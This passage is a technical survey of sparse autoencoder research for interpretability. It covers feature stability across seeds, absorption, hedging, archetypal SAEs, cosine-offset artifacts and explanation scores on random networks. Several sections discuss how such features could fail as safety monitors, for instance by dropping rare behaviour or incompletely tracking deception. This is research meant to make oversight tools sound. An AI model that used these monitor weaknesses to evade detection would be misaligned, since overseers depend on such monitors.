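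### What a stability filter throws away

In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Song and colleagues found a steeper relation between frequency and stability on Pythia-160M. Features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches in another run, while those active more than 26,700 times per million averaged 0.96.

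A filter that keeps only stable features may therefore discard signals of rare behaviour, including the kinds a safety monitor is meant to catch. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested the filter on such behaviour, but Song and colleagues' results on artificial data make it plausible. They grouped the true directions into clusters of different frequency, and the number of SAE features devoted to a cluster was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. A group of concepts ten times rarer than another would get about 25 times fewer features. Some runs might then have no feature for a rare concept, and a feature that another run did find would look unstable.

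However, much of what a filter discards seems to be of little interest. Among features with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that their rarest features were usually unshared, but that many unshared features were active more often than those shared by all their SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues came closest to testing how much is lost by filtering out unstable features. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Accuracy in detecting labelled concepts with a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673, while two scores based on deleting the features for a concept fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and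 from 0.107 to 0.090. Preferring stable features therefore did little harm for concepts that already have labelled datasets, but rare and unlabelled concepts could fare worse.

A strict filter also discards many features that are not unstable. Keeping only features with a reappearance probability of at least 0.95 removes 48% of the dictionary, although only 10% is unstable. Someone worried about rare behaviour could instead pool features from several runs and use the reappearance probability to decide which to examine first.

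### Feature absorption

The training objective rewards feature absorption, so retraining is unlikely to expose this error. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes features that seem to track a general concept but do not activate on some examples of it. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature activated on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" activated instead, and its decoder vector included the "starts with S" direction.

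The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $f_0$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_1$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" then has the activation $f_0 + f_1$. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction reconstructs this activation with two active features and incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE could instead learn the decoder vector $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ for "short" and leave the S feature off for that word, which gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training a TopK SAE favors absorption for a similar reason, because absorption frees one of the SAE's $K$ places.

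Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial directions. An SAE learned all four correctly when they were active independently, but absorption appeared when one was active only alongside another. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and warned that it matters most when a feature has to track a behaviour such as deception completely.

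Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for a more extreme outcome, in which one general feature replaces several specific ones. Suppose that $k$ members of a family, such as kinds of fruit, are active at once, and that each has an individual component of length $\alpha$ besides the direction they all share. If each active feature costs a fixed λ, separate features cost $\lambda k$, while one general feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general feature is cheaper when

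$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two active members and $\alpha^2 = 0.1$, the comparison favors merging the family once λ reaches 0.2. It doesn't depend on the seed, so the incentive to merge is the same in every run.

Reappearance probability is poorly suited to detecting absorption because it compares decoder vectors. In the "short" example, the S feature's decoder vector still points exactly along $f_0$, and only its encoder has a gap. Two runs could match perfectly on this feature whether both missed "short" or each missed a different word. According to *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), absorption patterns are partial minima of the training objective, meaning points where adjusting the encoder or the decoder alone cannot improve the objective. If there are several such points, different seeds may well leave different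 gaps. Comparing the tokens that activate matched features would reveal those differences, but not a gap common to all runs.

### Feature hedging

A second error, feature hedging, occurs when an SAE has too few features and the concepts are correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, analysed an SAE with a single feature and data with two perpendicular directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, where $f_2$ is active only when $f_1$ is. In one of their cases, $f_1$ is active alone in 10% of activations and together with $f_2$ in 30%. If the feature points at an angle θ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and the same vector serves as encoder and decoder, the expected squared error is

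$$0.1\,(1-\cos^2\theta) + 0.3\left(2-(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2\right)$$

A feature that represents $f_1$ perfectly has an error of 0.3. The error is lowest, at about 0.05, when θ is 40 degrees, so the best feature mixes the two concepts. Adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum.

Since the loss has only one minimum, runs that reach it learn the same mixture, and the feature has a reappearance probability of 1, much as in the clustering theorem. The mixture has a cosine of 0.76 with $f_1$, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would count it as a match for the true direction.

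To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old feature's decoder vector had included part of a missing concept's direction, that part should shrink once a new feature represents the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the old decoder vectors shifted along the directions of the new ones more than chance would predict, at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was worst in the smallest SAEs, whereas absorption gets worse as SAEs grow, so changing the size reduces one error but increases the other.

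Researchers have done little to test whether these errors recur across seeds in a real language model. Paulo and Belrose offer only indirect evidence about absorption. They note that it gets worse with fewer active features and longer training, yet both changes made their SAEs agree more, so they inferred that absorption isn't the main cause of disagreement between seeds. That fits the suspicion that absorption is an error that runs share, but the support is weak because they found no absorption in their own SAEs and the available measure was designed for a different part of the network.

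### Removing a feature and its match

Even without such errors, two features with similar decoder vectors can have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs or to different degrees. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, recorded the change $\delta$ in the network's output, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed, which gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

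$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2} \leq 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A second change that has the right direction but half the right size just passes.

In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of 2,560 matched pairs passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many SAE features. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so the passes weren't due to chance. High similarity didn't guarantee a pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2 with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

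Li also found a cheaper test, which compares what the two features add at the layer itself. For decoder vectors of length 1, the error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activation patterns and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With the same limit of 0.25, this predicted the full test correctly for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting.

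The usual threshold is lenient by this formula. For a given $c$, the error is at least $1 - c^2$, even if the two features are active on exactly the same inputs. With $c = 0.7$, that minimum is 0.51, about twice the limit. A pair can pass only if its decoder cosine is at least 0.87. A feature can therefore count as stable in the seed studies even if its matches would fail this test in every run.

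For monitoring, whether features activate on the same inputs matters more than what happens when they are removed, so the high correlations that Lim and colleagues found in a small language model are encouraging. Li's results are more concerning for anyone who wants to edit a model by removing a feature, though they come from image networks.

### More data and smaller dictionaries

More training data makes SAEs more reproducible, but they reach good benchmark scores with much less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations and detected labelled concepts almost as well as the reference SAEs. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK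 SAE had a counterpart in the reference after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For L1-trained SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%. The study varied the amount of data, not the seed, so these figures don't show how far reproducibility between seeds would eventually rise. The plateau on GPT-2 suggests that data alone won't remove all the instability.

Another option is to add a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to the loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the proportion of live features strictly shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Features counted as live if their encoder and decoder vectors were still reasonably aligned after training.

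The penalty also left about 90% of the dictionary's features dead. With 40 active features per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained in use. The number of shared features therefore grew far less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might do similarly well, but they did not train one.

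They also tested steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's decoder vector to the activations and checks whether the model's text moves towards the expected concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. These rates cover only features with a valid explanation. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty drops to 8%.

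The starting point of under 2% is surprising, since Lim and colleagues reported 64% stable features for TopK SAEs at the same layer of the same model. Their criterion was looser because it ignored encoder vectors, but that can't explain the whole gap, because fewer than 10% of the features in Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised SAEs had a match above 0.7 even when only decoder vectors were compared. The SAEs also differed in size and training recipe, and Lim and colleagues fed every run the same data in the same order, which they think made the features easier to match. A feature's reappearance probability therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the language model, so a feature that passes under one recipe may fail under another.

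## Archetypal autoencoders and stability caused by a shared starting point

The starting weights are part of the training recipe. Two runs that start with the same decoder vectors may learn similar features only because of that shared start. This seems to explain much of the stability reported for the archetypal SAE, which was proposed to fix seed instability.

### Decoder vectors built from data points

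Training can move an ordinary SAE's decoder vectors anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restricted them to weighted averages of real activations. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994. Averaging over every activation would require far too many weights, so Fel and colleagues first ran k-means and kept only the cluster centres, or centroids, of which they used 32,000. The dictionary is then

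$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Each row of $C$ is a fixed centroid, and each row of $D$ is a decoder vector. Training changes the weights $W$, not the decoder vectors directly. For example, if the centroids are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 6), the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the decoder vector (2.5, 2.5). No choice of weights can give a vector outside the triangle that the three centroids form. In general, the decoder vectors stay inside the convex hull of the centroids, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

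This can exclude directions the SAE needs for good reconstruction. A relaxed version therefore adds a small correction to each decoder vector, so that $D = WC + \Lambda$, where no row of $\Lambda$ can be longer than a chosen limit $\delta$.

Fel and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,000 features on DINOv2 activations and compared four runs with different seeds. Their stability score, calculated in much the same way as PW-MCC, was 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The constraint appeared to remove most of the instability while barely reducing explained variance, which was 0.893 for the archetypal SAE and 0.895 for the TopK SAE.

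### Why the constraint was supposed to help

In *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), a blog post about the work, Fel and colleagues explain that ordinary training often produces "floating" directions, which small changes in training can easily shift. Tying each direction to real data should prevent this. They also note that the gradient for the decoder vectors has two parts. One pulls the vectors towards the data, while the other depends on the current dictionary and therefore on where the run started. They suggest the second part may dominate in high dimensions.

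The paper supports this argument with a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. If the data matrices $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and each dictionary has $k$ decoder vectors, then

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \leq \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\left(\lVert A\rVert_F, \lVert A'\rVert_F\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. But when the two runs use identical data, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the second term remains. The bound holds for any two sets of weights, however different, so it doesn't show that training will bring them together. Two ordinary dictionaries with decoder vectors of length 1 can't be more than $2\sqrt{k}$ apart either, which is a tighter limit for any sizeable set of activations. The case for the constraint therefore rests on the experiments.

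### Identical dictionaries before training

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, June 2026) pointed out a problem with those experiments. The published code initializes $W$ as the identity matrix, so each decoder vector starts as a single centroid. Every run used the same centroids, so the distance between any two dictionaries was zero before training began.

The runs differed in their encoder weights and in the order of the training data, but these differences could affect the decoder vectors only gradually, through training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries, so training had to reduce an initial disagreement that the archetypal SAEs didn't have.

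Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, in the usual sense of agreement between final results, from stabilisation, the convergence of runs that began at different starting points. A shared starting point can produce stability without stabilisation. In the extreme case, two SAEs that start with the same dictionary and are never trained have a perfect stability score.

If runs start far apart and end close together, something they share, such as the data or the loss, must have made them converge. Runs that start from the same point may agree at the end only because training didn't move them far.

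A similar problem arises in k-means clustering. Bubeck and colleagues described a warning sign of too many clusters that depends on using different starting centres across runs, so a researcher who reused the same centres in every run would lose it.

Getting nearly the same dictionary every time makes the archetypal SAE useful to, for instance, a team that wants to keep its feature labels after retraining. But even if the k-means start counts as part of the method, the stability it produces doesn't show that the features are real. Fixing the seed and data order makes an ordinary SAE reproducible too, and nobody would take that as evidence that its features are real.

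### Separating the constraint from the start

Brzozowski and Chung ran two ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, to find out which part of the method produced the stability. They used DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, following Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, and activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M.

One ablation started the archetypal SAE's decoder vectors at the k-means centroids but let them move freely. The other started the decoder vectors of an ordinary TopK SAE at the same centroids. The table gives the distance between two trained dictionaries, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of their matched vectors, so lower values mean closer agreement.

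| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal without the constraint, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE with the k-means start was more stable than the full archetypal SAE on both networks. With the same start, adding the constraint made the dictionaries agree less and the reconstructions worse. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that the k-means start helps because centroids lie near dense regions of the data. The decoder vectors then have a shorter distance to move, so the order of the data can affect them less.

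The last two rows are identical because, as Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge, the two ablations amount to the same model written in two ways. They therefore count as one piece of evidence.

The loss of reconstruction quality on Pythia-160M is consistent with what Gerasimov and colleagues found. They left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison of stability methods partly because they couldn't get competitive reconstructions on text activations. Fel and colleagues had tested archetypal SAEs only on image networks.

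### Archetypal SAEs with different starts

The ablations show that the constraint isn't needed for the reported stability, but they don't show whether it would help runs that start from different points. To test this, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations and measured the distance between runs every 100 steps. For this test, they defined distance as the average distance from each decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which is quicker to compute than a one-to-one matching.

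With random starting weights and corrections, the archetypal dictionaries began about 0.88 apart, roughly as expected for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions. They converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs, and after 50 million tokens they were still about 0.35 apart, compared with about 0.17 for TopK. When they started from the shared centroids, the distance stayed at about zero throughout. This doesn't contradict the 0.170 in the table, which comes from different training runs and a stricter measure of distance.

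The random start may have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage, since they are designed to start at centroids. A fairer test might rerun k-means with a new seed for each SAE, so that each starts from sensible but different centroids. Brzozowski and Chung kept the centroids fixed even in the random-start condition, so their results don't show how SAEs trained this way would behave.

Their evidence is also narrow, covering one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with settings taken from the reference code. They note that longer training could change the order of the results. Their competing proposal, *Aligned Training* (2026), improves agreement across seeds by fixing the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. But neither fact gives another explanation for the table, where changing only an ordinary SAE's starting point cut the distance on DINOv2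 from 0.433 to 0.068.

### How a common offset makes vectors look alike

Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, with the stability score itself. Cosine similarity compares directions measured from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin on the same side, their centroids point in similar directions even when they represent different things.

For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the offset (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their dot product is 220 and each has a length of √221, so the similarity becomes 220/221, or about 0.995. Even (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions, have a similarity of about 0.995 after the same shift. Centring the data, which means subtracting the average activation from every activation, removes the offset and restores the original values.

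The offset in real activations is smaller but still matters. Centring reduced the average cosine similarity between two centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2.

We can estimate what this does to a stability score. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common offset and an individual part perpendicular to it, and that the individual parts have equal length. If the individual parts have a cosine of $c$, the full vectors have a cosine of

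$$q + (1-q)\,c$$

where $q$ is the offset's share of the squared length. Unrelated vectors have a $c$ of about 0, so the Pythia measurement suggests that $q$ is about 0.36. A pair with a true cosine of 0.5 would then score 0.68, and a pair with 0.9 would score 0.94. The offset therefore inflates poor matches much more than good ones. A pair would reach the usual threshold of 0.7 with a true cosine of only 0.53.

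Archetypal decoder vectors are especially prone to this problem because they are averages of centroids and inherit the offset. An ordinary SAE can store the offset in its decoder bias, $b_{dec}$, and leave it out of the decoder vectors.

It is unclear how much the offset affected the published result. Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardised each coordinate of their data, which normally includes subtracting the mean and would solve the problem. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying library. The library's documentation, *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, recommends k-means centroids without mentioning centring. The criticism of the shared start doesn't depend on this question, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the data in the ablations above.

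### Merits the critique leaves open

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Brzozowski and Chung criticise only the claim about stability. They accept that the constraint gives each decoder vector a clear meaning as a mixture of representative data points, and that it limits the vectors' length. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which predates the critique, suggests another reason to build features this way. It hypothesises that image networks represent an image patch by its closeness to several landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. If so, mixtures of data points might suit these networks better than unconstrained directions.

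Fel and colleagues also ran two tests with known answers, which provide better evidence than agreement between runs. In one, they made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20 and checked whether a single SAE feature indicated whether a given object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.945 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.814 for TopK. The difference is larger than it looks because always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with 20 equally common objects.

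The other test compared decoder vectors with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. For SAEs with 32,000 features on the ConvNeXt network, the average similarity between each class direction and its closest decoder vector was 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for the TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung didn't repeat either test, so their work doesn't overturn either result. But both results could also depend partly on the k-means start. Here too, a comparison with an ordinary SAE that starts from the same centroids would show whether the constraint itself helps to recover known concepts.

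### What a stability report needs to state

A stability score means little unless the report states what differed between the runs. Brzozowski and Chung note that Paulo and Belrose, and also Song and colleagues, changed only the starting weights, whereas Fel and colleagues changed the order of the data but kept the starting dictionary. The word "seed" can refer to either. A report should state separately whether the encoder weights, the decoder weights and the order of the data varied and, if the method uses centroids, whether each run computed its own.

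The report should state whether the researchers centred the data before computing centroids and training the SAEs, and ideally give the score that unrelated vectors would get. Comparing when matched features are active also helps, because *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can look fairly stable while their features' activations differ between runs.

Finally, the report should show how the distance between runs changed during training. A fall from a high starting distance is evidence of stabilisation, but a curve that starts at zero can't show such a fall. Runs that converge may still share an error, such as feature hedging.

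Measuring stability at only one point in training can also mislead when the starts are independent. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. When Liu reset inactive features during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level of runs without resets, so a measurement at epoch 10 alone would have overstated the stability of the fully trained SAEs.

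## Explanation scores on random networks and random features

Even if a feature reappears in every run, the person monitoring it still has to understand what it represents. An SAE has too many features to study each one by hand, so researchers have one language model write a short description of every feature and another model check it. The resulting explanation score requires no concept labels and could be used to choose which features to monitor, by keeping those with the highest scores, but features can also score well when the language model the SAE was trained on has random weights, or when parts of the SAE do.

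### Versions of the explanation score

A judge model tests a description by using it to predict where the feature is active in new passages. In one version of this task, called simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the feature responds to every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real values. Simulation is expensive, so most researchers now use simpler tasks. In detection, the judge decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether these are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its own pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

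A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the first model described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In its main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

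They tried this on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. The researchers themselves served as the human judges. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the tenth with the strongest activity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the humans did (ρ = 0.85). A method that needs less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the activating passages were, agreed less with the humans (correlation of 0.48).

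Intruder detection avoids errors in the description, but it still only measures whether a judge can see a pattern in the passages. If a feature responds to one particular word, the judge would find the intruder very easily, since the same word would be highlighted in the other four passages.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a network has to learn anything for its features to score well. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

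- the ordinary trained model,
- the model with its original random weights, before any training,
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance,
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching output weights, and
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

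Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 features sampled from each SAE and also acted as the judge. The main score was the AUROC for fuzzing, which is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped from layer to layer, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. In explained variance, the trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than to the control. These patterns held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data on two of the models, and when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs on another.

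The score could also miss differences in the quality of the SAEs. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two features per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, which had 64 features per dimension and 32 active, but their explanation scores were similar. The score did detect SAEs that had hardly been trained, at least in later layers, where SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored much lower.

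### Where the structure comes from

Scores may have stayed high on random networks because these networks still give the same word the same input vector every time. The scores collapsed only in the control, where the researchers removed that consistency.

Language is also sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all the possible words and subjects, and a random network can preserve this sparsity. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code and the columns of $D$ are the directions it uses. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

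$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions but not the sparse code, so an SAE could find the same features afterward as before, even though $W$ encodes no information about language.

Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can add sparse structure. They passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. When the inputs were pure Gaussian noise, the SAEs trained on the outputs needed less total activity than those trained on the inputs to explain the same share of the variance. They did not establish which of the two effects matters more in a full language model.

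### Features that respond to a single word

The random networks' features were simpler than their scores suggest. Heap and colleagues published a few randomly chosen examples, and every one from a random network responded to a single word or fragment, such as "small", "tasks" or "Stark", in the passages that activated it most strongly. The descriptions could sound much more abstract. For example, the feature for "small" supposedly covered adjectives of size and things described by their size.

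A description that is too broad can score well because the test passages are not representative of ordinary text. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "small", but its description is "words about size". The test has 50 passages with "small" and 50 random ones, three of which contain another size word, such as "large". A judge who relies on the description makes three mistakes and scores 0.97. If "small" occurs in one passage in a thousand in ordinary text, and other size words occur in 6% of the rest, the judge would wrongly pick out about 60 passages for each correct one. Someone who chose this feature to detect mentions of size would miss nearly all of them.

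To measure how specific a feature is to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

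Entropy was consistently high in the control, where the features had no clear meaning, so it is not a measure of quality. It was more informative when combined with the explanation score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanation scores. The trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores, which suggests that they responded to a meaning shared by different words. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a preliminary measure.

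Some researchers had a similar explanation for the original result. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant argued that random and trained networks score alike because single-token features are the easiest to explain. Another blamed the evaluation methods and expected the random networks' features to be much worse on inspection. The discussion also quoted an earlier control by Anthropic, which had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

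Heap and colleagues now take much the same view. They first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but later changed the title to blame the metrics. They also state that SAEs may learn more from trained networks than from random ones.

Someone building a monitor will use a trained model, so what matters is which of its features score highest, rather than the similar averages in themselves. Low entropy still went with high scores in the trained model, though less strongly, so sorting by explanation score would tend to favour features for single words. Such features may be useful for detecting a particular slur, but less so for detecting deception, which can use any words.

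### Which planted features are missing

Good reconstruction can be just as misleading as a good explanation. In the harder synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the planted directions ranged in frequency from about three activations per million samples to about 6% of all samples. Three of the four SAE designs missed nearly all but the most common directions. One of the three, Matryoshka, found slightly more of the moderately common directions but missed some of the most common ones.

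Korznikov and colleagues think TopK recovered more because its strict limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest decoder vector was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The gap in explained variance was much smaller, with 0.90 for TopK and 0.77 to 0.84 for the others.

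### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues used random controls. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
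- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each feature responds stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds for activity and the decoder.

In the best-known comparison of explanation scores, a restricted SAE scored 0.87 and a fully trained one scored 0.90. For the BatchTopK design, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. If a high score required learned features, the restricted SAEs should have done much worse.

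The researchers also used two tests that need labels. For sparse probing, they used the one or five features that best separate labelled examples of a concept. The editing test changes feature values to alter one fact without affecting others. For example, after the edit, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

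| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single restricted SAE matched the trained one on everything.

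Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better. In the other layers tested, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the small gaps there may mean that the test hardly worked for any of them.

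With three seeds per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The explanation scores came from a single run, so there is no similar significance test for them.

Korznikov and colleagues originally concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised paper, they conclude only that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they say this is not a verdict against SAEs in general. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion better. Their remark that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real models also calls for caution, because they base it on restricted TopK SAEs scoring close to trained ones on metrics they consider unable to detect real features.

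### What the frozen SAEs still learn

A restricted SAE is only partly random, and its explanation score may depend on the parts that can still learn. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still find directions that respond to recognisable concepts. The encoder also determines when a feature is active, which is what the score depends on. A good score for such an SAE therefore doesn't mean that random features are easy to explain.

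The explanation score gives almost no information about the decoder vectors. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any of the 73,728 decoder vectors in a soft-frozen SAE reaching a given direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space is less than $10^{-315}$, yet the features can still score 0.88. This limitation matters for steering and for stability scores that compare decoder vectors, but less for a monitor that only checks whether a feature is active.

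The frozen encoder is the stricter control for explanation scores, because each feature responds to a random direction. Scores were lower with it, so learning the encoder does help, but about 30% of the sampled features still scored above 0.7. If that share holds for the whole dictionary, a researcher with a cutoff of 0.7 would keep about 22,000 features whose directions were never trained. Some frozen-encoder features had plausible descriptions, and Korznikov and colleagues include one among their examples of features they consider abstract and coherent.

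Ordinary SAEs may also rely on their random starting directions. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%, though most of its decoder vectors had barely changed direction. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that much of the improvement comes from combining nearly random directions efficiently.

They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and examining the gap on each measure separately. The frozen-encoder version is probably the most useful of the three for a monitor, since the monitor will use the encoder's output.

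### Would retraining expose the random features?

Korznikov and colleagues did not match the features of their restricted SAEs across seeds, so this estimate is inferred from the geometry. If each run draws its own random directions uniformly from Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a frozen decoder vector's best match among the 73,728 from another run would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. That is far below the usual threshold of 0.7, so almost no features would count as stable.

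The soft-frozen decoder should fail as well. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a learned component of length at most 0.6. If two runs with unrelated starting directions learned the same direction as strongly as this limit allows, the cosine between their vectors would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

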